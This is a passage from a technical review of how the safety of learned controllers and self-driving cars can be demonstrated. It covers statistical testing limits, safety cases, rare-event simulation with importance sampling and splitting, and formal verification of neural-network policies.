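In the favourable case, 69 million miles of driving raise confidence only from 90% to 95%. Developers who started at 95% would not have to drive at all. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from the evidence behind the prior, which critics can reasonably ask to see.

A good track record is one possible source of confidence. If a company has used a method n times and succeeded every time, an observer who starts with a uniform prior on its success rate should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini use this formula to show how little a short record proves. Being 90% confident of the next success would require eight successes in a row. Here, a success would be a car design with a hundredth of the human fatality rate, and demonstrating that by driving alone would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles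 per design. The earlier products would also have to be similar enough to the new one, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

Zhao and colleagues place more hope in simple backup systems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check these with established methods. Zhao and colleagues concede that researchers still have to work out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars. In his 2025 reply to Jones, Strigini wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

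Systems can be very safe even if testing alone cannot show it. Airliners that depend on complex software have an excellent safety record, as Strigini (2025) acknowledged in a workshop talk on the limits of such claims. Engineers achieved very low failure rates in these aircraft, but they learned how low only after many years of flying.

### Modest claims and gradual release

If nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for complex software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not need one. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry under which safety analysts could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the same 3/p rule, about 30,000 failure-free demands are enough to support a claim of that failure rate at 95% confidence, provided they are representative of real demands. The plant needs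 other, separate protection to achieve the rest of the reliability it requires.

The civil aviation software guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could verify one, and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that a regulator who needs a very low failure probability is then accepting evidence that cannot establish it.

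Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and regulations that are reviewed on a schedule as evidence accumulates. The formula t/(t + s) helps to explain the appeal of small steps. After t hours without a serious failure, an observer who began with the flat prior would give a fleet a 91% chance of running for another t/10 hours without one. Any failure would also come while the fleet is still fairly small. But the risk falls on the people who use or encounter the early vehicles, while later users get most of the benefit. Strigini points out that another RAND report favoured rapid adoption despite the difficulty of proving safety, because self-driving cars would then make roads much safer sooner. Better statistics would not settle this disagreement, which is partly about ethics.

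Gradual release works only if someone notices warning signs. Zhao and colleagues warn against using test drivers' *disengagements*, the occasions when control passes from the car to the human driver, as a measure of safety, though they are far more common than crashes and may seem convenient to use. A nervous driver may take over without need, and a driver who has come to trust the car may miss a real danger. As the car improves, its driver may become less alert, so disengagements can fall because the driver is missing dangers. Even a steady decline would not show that the latest update was safe.

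### A safety case for a learned component

Engineers bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlined a safety case for agents that keep learning after deployment. The engineers must argue that at all times the system is in a safe configuration, changing safely to another one, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Because the agent keeps changing, they must also update the argument during operation. Bragg and Habli left the evidence for each part of the argument to later work.

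*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed procedure, AMLAS-RL, which has six stages and adapts an existing method for other kinds of machine learning. Its example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo.

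The engineers first set the safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. They then translate these into requirements for the learned policy. This takes little work here because the policy controls the whole vehicle, but they also note which requirements conflict with reaching the destination quickly.

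The third stage covers data. Because the agent produces its own data, the engineers write a training plan instead of specifying a fixed data set. They consider whether the simulator is accurate, whether it covers the conditions of use and whether the agent will visit important states often enough. The developers also plan their own tests. A separate team plans the verification and keeps that plan from the developers, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

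In the fourth stage, the developers train the policy, rewarding progress towards the destination and subtracting 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They then run 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. In the fifth stage, the verification team runs 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle starts 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 trials and calculates the results from it. The table shows Imrie and colleagues' results.

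| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Starts near obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches destination: at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Time in unsafe zones: at most 20 steps | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collisions: at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy met every requirement in the general tests but failed to meet two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage to revise the plans. Only a policy that passes verification goes on to the sixth stage, where engineers test it in the complete delivery system and log its errors.

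The example shows the value of testing difficult situations separately, because random trials contain too few of them to change the average much. The numbers are less conclusive. With 250 trials, the standard error of the 57.6% success rate is about three percentage points, so the shortfall could be due to chance. The developers' pass by 0.2 points in 1,000 trials could also be due to chance. The 16 steps spent in unsafe zones is an average over missions, so many missions could have exceeded 20. The procedure organises the evidence and makes such weaknesses easier to find, but the limits that Butler and Finelli described would still apply to a requirement of one collision in a billion missions.

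### Hazard analysis of a drone

Engineers can use a hazard analysis to choose which difficult situations to test. They start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the actions and conditions that could cause it. In *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Their later paper, *RL-STPA* (2026), describes the method more fully. The method is based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, not just as breakdowns of its parts.

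Analysts usually define the losses and hazards to prevent, then draw a diagram of the system's controllers. Here a single neural network flew the entire mission, so the researchers instead divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For each part, they asked how the drone's actions could be unsafe. During obstacle avoidance, for example, it might fail to turn for a tree, turn when there is no tree, or turn too late or by the wrong amount. They then varied the conditions to see which of these errors occurred.

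In calm air, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test flights, although it sometimes came closer than the permitted 25 centimetres. A cluster of three trees reduced its success rate to 90%. With a single tree and a wind of 4.5 metres per second, it succeeded in 95% of flights, but this fell to 55% at 9 metres per second and 40% at 18. Most failures came from turning too little or too much. The researchers concluded that the drone had not experienced enough wind in training, and they added stages with gradually stronger winds, after which the success rate rose from 55% to 95%.

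This result supports the case for more varied training, and the hazard analysis added something varied training lacks by itself: a systematic way to look for what the simulator left out. If the retrained drone also made 20 flights, an improvement this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But 19 successes in 20 flights are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 22%, and even 20 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 14%. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless judged the original drone safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, in conditions close to those of its training, after it failed once in 20 test flights at that wind speed.

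## The view that rare failures can be found and counted in simulation

Road tests for very low failure rates take so long because almost all driving is uneventful. In a simulator, engineers can make the car ahead brake hard in every second run, count the crashes, and then correct the count for how much rarer hard braking is on real roads. This method is called rare-event simulation, and its supporters think it can measure failure rates of one in a million or lower with a practical amount of computing.

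### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues extend this idea into a general position they call *provable probabilistic safety*. Developers would prove that a system's residual risk is below a chosen threshold θ, rather than that it never fails, and then keep improving the system and lowering θ. The right threshold depends on the use. Their examples are the usual 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and, for self-driving cars, a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per head of population, which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

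A proof of probabilistic safety is more demanding than plain testing in a simulator because it also has to limit the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world. In plain testing, engineers run a number of scenarios, record the share that end badly and add a confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance in which scenarios came up, but not for a simulated car that brakes better than the real one or simulated drivers who are more patient than real ones.

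Finding and counting rare failures is less demanding than proving that every possible scenario is safe. The time a computer needs for such a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the usual simplifications make the conclusions too cautious to be useful. He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real traffic. Their approach allows a car to fail in some scenarios, as long as these are rare enough, so it can rely largely on statistics. The approach is still a research programme, and they say nobody can assure its performance in real applications until a general framework exists.

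The programme involves finding failures and estimating how often they occur, two tasks that are easy to confuse. A single crash can reveal a fault, even if the search that produced it was contrived. Estimating the failure rate also requires knowing how likely each kind of crash is in real use.

### Finding a failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. The tested policy stays fixed, and a second agent controls disturbances that would otherwise be random. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an application in which the second agent controlled a pedestrian's movements and the noise in a car's sensors, and earned reward when the car hit the pedestrian. Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how likely each disturbance is, so the agent looks for the most probable failure rather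 than one that requires the pedestrian to behave absurdly.

If the tested policy almost never fails, the second agent almost never earns a reward and has little to learn from. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues addressed this by training a network on episodes from less robust agents to predict which starting conditions led to failure. Weaker agents gave them more failures to learn from: their humanoid fell far more often early in training than at the end. They then tested the finished agent where the predicted risk was highest. This found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, but it relies on a strong agent failing in much the same situations as a weak one.

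A tester can also use common sense about which tasks are hard. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) propose Prior Random Testing, in which the tester first states which starting conditions look hardest. For an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart, these are the extremes of position, speed and angle. For one driving an underpowered car out of a valley, the hardest start is at a standstill near the bottom. The algorithm begins with such cases and then places each new test in the largest gap between the earlier ones, because agents sometimes pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

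The table shows how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. The last column gives the best result from four other recent methods.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random testing | Prior Random Testing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 226 | 492 | 63 | 658 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 | 567 |
| Driving out of a valley | 56 | 2,177 | 444 | 96 |
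| Walking humanoid | 112 | 1,261 | 525 | 1,117 |

In the pole-balancing task, all four other methods did worse than random testing. Three of them treat low rewards as a sign of trouble, and every successful run in this task earns the same reward. One of these three did much better in the valley, although its count of 96 tests excludes 2,000 preparatory runs.

Prior Random Testing's speedup for the humanoid is probably smaller than 2.4 times. The humanoid failed 112 times in 100,000 tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure, and the 1,261 it needed was somewhat unlucky. Compared with the expected 893, Prior Random Testing was 1.7 times as fast. All four agents also failed at least once in 2,000 random tests, so the experiment does not show how well the method would find a failure that happens once in a million tests.

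None of these searches gives a failure rate. The pole-balancing agent failed after 63 tests on average because the tests were unusually hard, so that figure does not show how often it fails in ordinary runs.

### The cost of naive sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability μ is to simulate N ordinary runs and divide the number of failures by N. Each run counts as 1 with probability μ and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ). The average of N independent runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error, which is the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

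Relative error = √[(1 − μ)/(μN)].

When failures are rare, 1 − μ is almost 1, so the relative error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of μN, the expected number of failures. A hundred failures give an error of about 10%, however many runs it takes to collect them. Collecting that many takes about 100 million runs if μ is 10⁻⁶ and 100 billion if μ is 10⁻⁹.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then gives each one less weight. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in operation, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Each failure counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, so the estimate is

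μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average because the q in the weight cancels the q with which the simulator draws the run: Σ q(x) [p(x)/q(x)] f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = μ. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every failure that could happen in operation.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one run in 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those runs and in no others. The true crash probability is 10⁻⁶. If engineers make the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of all runs, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they can expect about 50 crashes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or 10⁻⁶. The relative error is about 14%. Naive sampling would need about 50 million runs to be as accurate.

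The ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every weight would then equal μ, and one run would give μ exactly. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing μ, but an algorithm can approach it gradually. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of runs, picks out those that came closest to failure, and changes q to make similar runs more likely. It repeats this with a stricter standard each time until the selected runs are real failures. Corso and colleagues extended the method to long sequences of events by training a network to choose the disturbance at every step.

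Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, tested a related method on an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling into lava. The agent failed about four times in a thousand. Their method converged on this rate after an average of 552 episodes, while naive sampling took 19,306, about 35 times as many. Because the method's episodes were longer, it was only about nine times as fast when measured in time steps.

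### Splitting

The other main technique, splitting, makes better use of runs that are already going wrong, without changing the probabilities. Engineers define a series of increasingly dangerous levels that a run must pass through before it fails. For a car closing on the vehicle ahead, these could be shorter and shorter times to collision. The probability of failure is then the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of getting from there to the next, and so on.

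Suppose a crash is the last of six stages, and a run has a probability of 0.1 of reaching the first stage and of moving from each stage to the next. The true probability of a crash is then 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. Engineers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first stage. They save the simulator's state as each run does so, then start 1,000 new runs from these saved states. About 100 of the new runs reach the second stage, and the engineers save those states in turn. After six stages and 6,000 runs, they multiply the six observed fractions to estimate the probability of a crash.

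The formula for naive sampling gives each fraction a relative error of √[0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)], or about 9.5%. When independent estimates are multiplied, the squares of their small relative errors add up, so the product has a relative error of about √6 × 9.5%, or 23%. Naive sampling would need about 19 million runs for the same accuracy. With only 6,000 runs, the chance of it producing no crashes would be 99.4%.

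This is the ideal case, but in practice many later runs descend from the same few early ones, so the stages are not independent. If only three of the 100 saved states could really lead to a crash, the result would depend heavily on whether the engineers happened to save those three. The simulator must also be able to restart from the middle of a run and continue differently each time. Most importantly, the levels have to track the danger. A car that misreads a sign and drives confidently into a closed tunnel may show no warning until the last second, so there would be no intermediate levels.

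Engineers can also use near misses to estimate how often crashes will happen without observing any. He and colleagues describe a method that measures the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A value of zero or less means a crash. Engineers can fit a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero. He and colleagues caution that the theory's assumptions may not hold in most practical cases.

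### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues tested rare-event simulation on self-driving cars by training simulated traffic to measure how often a car crashes. They started with a model of ordinary traffic based on recordings of real drivers. A neural network then adjusted the probability that the most critical car nearby would make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The other cars continued to drive naturally, and importance weights corrected the estimated crash rate for the extra danger.

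The network also has to learn from crashes, so it too is subject to Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity". The researchers removed every moment when a crash was not a realistic possibility within a short time, such as a second, and joined the remaining moments together. In a preliminary experiment, a network controlled eight cars and earned reward only for making the tested car crash. The editing removed 80.5% of the episodes entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. An ordinary algorithm trained on all the data made no progress, while the one trained on the edited data learned tactics such as using three cars to box in the tested car.

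The researchers derived the reward from the variance of the estimate, because causing as many crashes as possible is the wrong goal for measurement. A run without a crash receives zero, and a crash receives a penalty that grows with its importance weight. Crashes with large weights are those the network has not made common enough, and they make the estimate unstable.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

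| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of tests in natural traffic and 3.21 × 10⁻³ of tests in the trained traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times as fast. The crashes there had unequal weights, so reaching the required accuracy took about 290 of them, compared with about 30 in natural traffic.

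To validate the method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in natural traffic. The weighted estimates matched the overall crash rate in these tests and the frequencies of different types of crash, impact speeds and near misses, within the precision of the tests. This is good evidence for the overall rate but weaker evidence for individual types of crash, because 234 million tests at that rate contain only about 37 crashes.

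In the tests on a physical track, the researchers fed simulated cars into the view of a real Lincoln MKZ running open-source driving software. Nobody could drive 25 million natural tests on a track, so these larger speed-ups did not have the same direct check.

The method doesn't depend on how the tested car makes its decisions. Testing a second driving model in the same trained traffic required no retraining and was about a thousand times faster than testing it in natural traffic. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, which included a car driven by a deep reinforcement-learning policy. Both versions draw on recorded driving behaviour. The 2023 study mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, and left weather, temporary changes such as roadworks,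 and several other conditions to later work.

### Failures that the search misses

Importance sampling can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose a car has two faults, each of which causes a crash with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ per run. One involves cars that cut in, and the other involves debris on the road. If the altered simulator produces many cut-ins but no debris, the estimate will be half the true value. More runs will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

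If the altered simulator does produce the debris crash, even if only once in a billion runs, the estimate is correct on average. But in 100,000 runs there is a 99.99% chance that the crash never appears and the estimate is again about half the true value. In the remaining 0.01% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 500 makes the estimate about 5,000 times too high.

Search algorithms are prone to this error because they tend to settle on the first kind of failure they find. When Corso and colleagues tested a controller for an inverted pendulum, adaptive stress testing concentrated on one type of failure. Their own method combines runs from several trained networks, which helps cover different types. They also describe defensive importance sampling, in which some runs come from the ordinary distribution. If these make up a tenth of all runs, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents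 wild overestimates, but the ordinary runs will not reliably find a missed fault. Ten thousand of them would have only a 0.5% chance of containing the debris crash.

Feng and colleagues had a similar problem when their network learned only from runs generated with its current policy. The network caused more and more crashes, yet the estimate of the natural crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy. They could detect the error because the car crashed often enough to check the estimate against natural traffic. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, that comparison would be impractical.

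### Weights over long runs

A run's importance weight is the product of one factor for each random choice whose odds the engineers have changed. Suppose a simulator chooses between two equally likely options at each step, and the engineers change the odds to 60:40. Each step then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 or 0.5/0.4. The average squared weight grows by a factor of about 1.04 per step, reaching 59 after 100 steps and about 5 × 10¹⁷ after 1,000. As a rough guide, 59 weighted runs of 100 steps are about as informative as one ordinary run. Nearly all runs end up with tiny weights, and a few with enormous weights dominate the estimate.

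Feng and colleagues avoid most of this growth by changing the traffic only at critical moments, which make up less than half a percent of all steps. At all other steps the factor is exactly 1. On the three-lane highway, their method still needed more total driving when the runs were longer, about 18,000 km with 400-metre runs and 45,000 km with 25 km runs.

Altering the probabilities at only a few steps works well for crashes that one or two hostile manoeuvres can provoke, but less well for failures that build up from hundreds of small disturbances, such as a sensor that drifts slowly over an hour. To make that kind of failure common, engineers would have to alter the probabilities at many steps.

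### Scenario catalogues and their frequencies

Carmakers often organise simulation around a catalogue of scenarios. Engineers divide the operating domain into types, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing at a junction, and test variations of each. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that even complete coverage of a catalogue does not give a failure rate. For that, engineers need

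μ = Σ Oᵢ θᵢ,

where Oᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to type i and θᵢ is the probability of failure in that type.

Suppose cut-ins make up 1% of scenarios and the car fails in one in 100,000 of them, while debris makes up one scenario in 100,000 and the car fails in 1% of those. Each type contributes 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate. If debris is ten times as common as the engineers thought, the total rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, although every test result stays the same. The rarest types can have a large effect on the total, and their frequencies are the hardest to measure. New roads and roadworks also change these frequencies. Within each type, engineers usually concentrate on difficult variations, so they need importance weights there as well.

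Even for finding faults, random driving is sometimes better than a catalogue of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a car with a single fault in one type of scenario. Suppose the catalogue divides 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, and the car fails in 1% of cases of the faulty type. The catalogue has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, however common that type is in real driving. Testing 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios has only about a 10% chance if the faulty type makes up 0.1% of real driving, but is almost certain to find the fault if it makes up 10%. An equal division of tests is therefore better for faults in unusual scenarios and worse for faults in common ones, which are often more dangerous because they occur much more often.

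In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the sample both resembles real traffic and includes high-risk cases.

### Bounding the simulator's error

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results of their simulation of natural traffic. Simulation alone cannot show whether the simulated crash rate matches that of a real road.

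He and colleagues include the question in their proof. They show that the residual risk is below θ if

measured failure rate + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ.

The sampling error is the difference between the measured rate and the true rate in the simulator. The system error is the change in failure probability when the real car replaces the simulated one, and the environment error is the further change when real surroundings replace simulated ones.

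Suppose θ is 10⁻⁶, the measured rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the sampling error is at most 10⁻⁷. The system and environment errors must then total less than 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the simulator has no floods, but one real trip in 100,000 meets a flood and the car crashes on a tenth of those trips, this omission alone adds an error of 10⁻⁶, twice the limit.

He and colleagues suggest limiting the system error by measuring separately how far the simulated car's perception, decisions and control differ from the real car's, then correcting the simulator where the gap is widest. For the environment error, they propose generative models trained on verified data, together with statistical methods that estimate how much more or less likely a scenario is in reality than in the simulator. Where people may react unpredictably to the machine, engineers would assume the worst reasonably possible behaviour. These are directions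 for research, and He and colleagues do not calculate either error for an actual car.

They also propose to prove mathematically that the car is safe in an easier set of scenarios and to sample only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of scenarios, each sampled run provides as much information as about 100 ordinary ones. By their calculation, though, this reduces only the sampling error. The system and environment errors stay the same because they come entirely from scenarios in which the car can fail, and the proof covers none of those.

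Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator directly. Engineers estimate the same failure probability on the road and in simulation, and accept the simulator if they are confident enough that the two estimates are close. In the paper's example, the engineers require 95% confidence that the estimates differ by less than two percentage points. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%, still below the requirement. After the engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

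They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and obtain a rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval overstates the precision of the result, because the check allowed a difference of two percentage points, which is far wider than the interval. The example also works only because near misses are common. In 500 road scenarios, a car with a crash probability of 10⁻⁶ will almost certainly have no crashes, so a simulator in which the car can never crash would match the road results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They regard a failed check as useful evidence against a simulator, but think that trust in one must also depend on how good its physical models are and how well it was developed. They leave the question of how to combine such evidence to future work.

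Checking the crash rate directly on the road would require much of the driving that simulation is supposed to replace. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods for reducing road tests of driver-assistance and automated-driving systems. They found several promising methods, but each had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and none could fully replace road tests.

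He and colleagues say that a single software update can change a policy so much that developers must repeat the proof each time. They know of no effective solution in use. Faster estimation makes repetition feasible, since simulating 91,000 short drives for every release is much easier than simulating 190 million. But the developer also has to check again that the simulated car behaves like the real one, which still requires a real car.

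## The view that safety should be proved mathematically

Rare-event simulation still consists of separate runs, so its estimate omits any fault that none of the runs exposes. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. The proof that x² is never negative, for example, holds for every real number. Supporters of formal verification want proofs of this kind for learned policies, such as a proof that a car avoids a collision from every combination of speed and distance in some range, including combinations that no test would sample.

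Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the broadest version of this view in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that developers of safety-critical AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, and that testing cannot provide a strong one because testers may overlook a serious failure and conditions may change after release. As a comparison, they cite bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

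Their guarantee needs a *world model*, a *safety specification* and a *verifier*. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a car, it would include tyre friction, braking force and how other road users might move. The specification states which outcomes are acceptable, such as never touching another vehicle. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the policy meets the specification in the world model. The programme also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, similar to the statistical thresholds He and colleagues propose.

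### Bounding a network's output

The simplest specifications concern a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The robot's distance sensor is noisy, so the readings could fall anywhere in a small range. The verifier has to show that no readings in that range make the policy choose "forward".

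Many policies are networks of ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A verifier can use interval arithmetic to calculate lower and upper limits on each unit's value, layer by layer, until it reaches the network's output. The limits are always valid, but they may be too wide to prove that the policy is safe.

Interval arithmetic can overestimate a network's maximum output because it treats units as if they could vary independently. In the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive at the same time.

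Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so they prove the true bound.

Verifiers can also get tighter limits by keeping track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the bound without any split. The program α,β-CROWN, which combines such straight-line bounds with case splits, came first in the 2025 contest that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

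In larger networks, straight lines are rarely enough and more splits are needed. Each unit that could be on or off doubles the number of cases, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Twenty units give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers usually need far fewer splits, because many units stay on or off throughout a small region and good bounds settle many cases early.

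### ACAS Xu

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2016 Julian and colleagues compressed its policy into neural networks. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a program that proved properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any earlier methods had verified.

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. ACAS Xu is now a routine benchmark, and Marzari and colleagues found that many tools perform similarly on it. The 2025 contest also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Difficulty depends not only on a network's size but also on how much of the input can vary. Some of the properties for that classifier let just one pixel vary, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values.

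The ACAS Xu properties concerned the advice a network gives at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft respond to them.

### From one decision to a whole journey

To verify a running system, a program can calculate the system's reachable set, which contains every state it could be in at a given time. The program starts with a set of initial states, such as all speeds between 19 and 20 metres per second. It bounds the actions the policy could choose from those states, then uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow. Those states become the starting set for the next step.

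If the calculated reachable set never overlaps the unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the program has calculated. If the set at some step fits inside the previous one, the system can never leave the earlier set, and the proof holds for all later steps. The calculated set must contain the true set but may be larger, so the system may still be safe even if the calculated set overlaps the unsafe states.

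The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such programs. One of its benchmarks, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and advises a pilot every second whether to climb, descend or hold. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below. The specification requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always reacts with medium force, the programs proved this for descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot reacts in the worst permitted way, only the slowest descent passed. Each check took less than half a second.

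The violations at the two fastest rates reveal little about the networks. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second has a gap of only about 99.5 feet after two seconds, even with the strongest pull-up in the benchmark, so no advice could have met the specification. A violation also does not mean a near collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end. A verifier checks only the specification its users write, so they have to check that the specification is the right one.

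### Barrier certificates

Reachable sets follow a system step by step. A barrier certificate can prove safety for all time without doing so. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the policy makes B increase.

To get from an initial state to an unsafe one, the system would have to reach a state where B is zero, and B would then have to fall below zero. The third condition rules this out by requiring B to be rising wherever it is zero.

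Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. Let B = d − v²/10, where v²/10 is the car's stopping distance if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the car has gone past the obstacle, d is negative, so B is too. At 20 metres per second, B reaches zero when the obstacle is 40 metres away. If the policy then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by 20 metres per second but the stopping distance shrinks by 24, so B rises by 4 metres per second. At any speed v, it rises by 0.2v. The verifier only has to show that the policy brakes this hard on the boundary, where B = 0, until the car stops. Further away, any action is acceptable as long as the policy starts braking in time.

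Finding B is the hard part. For a car and a wall, it follows from school physics, but for a complicated machine, engineers often have to train a second neural network to represent it. Marzari and colleagues point out that engineers must then verify that network too.

### The largest verified controllers

The table shows some of the most demanding results from the 2026 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. "States" is the number of quantities that describe the system.

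| Task | States | Hidden layers | Trained by reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor rising to a set height | 12 | 3 × 64 units | Not stated | Proved in 33 seconds by one tool and 58 minutes by another; a third failed |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 units | Yes | Proved in 135 and 412 seconds by two tools; a third failed |
| Robot passing an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 units | Yes | Proved in 2 to 33 seconds by four tools |
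| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 units | Yes | Not proved by either tool that tried |

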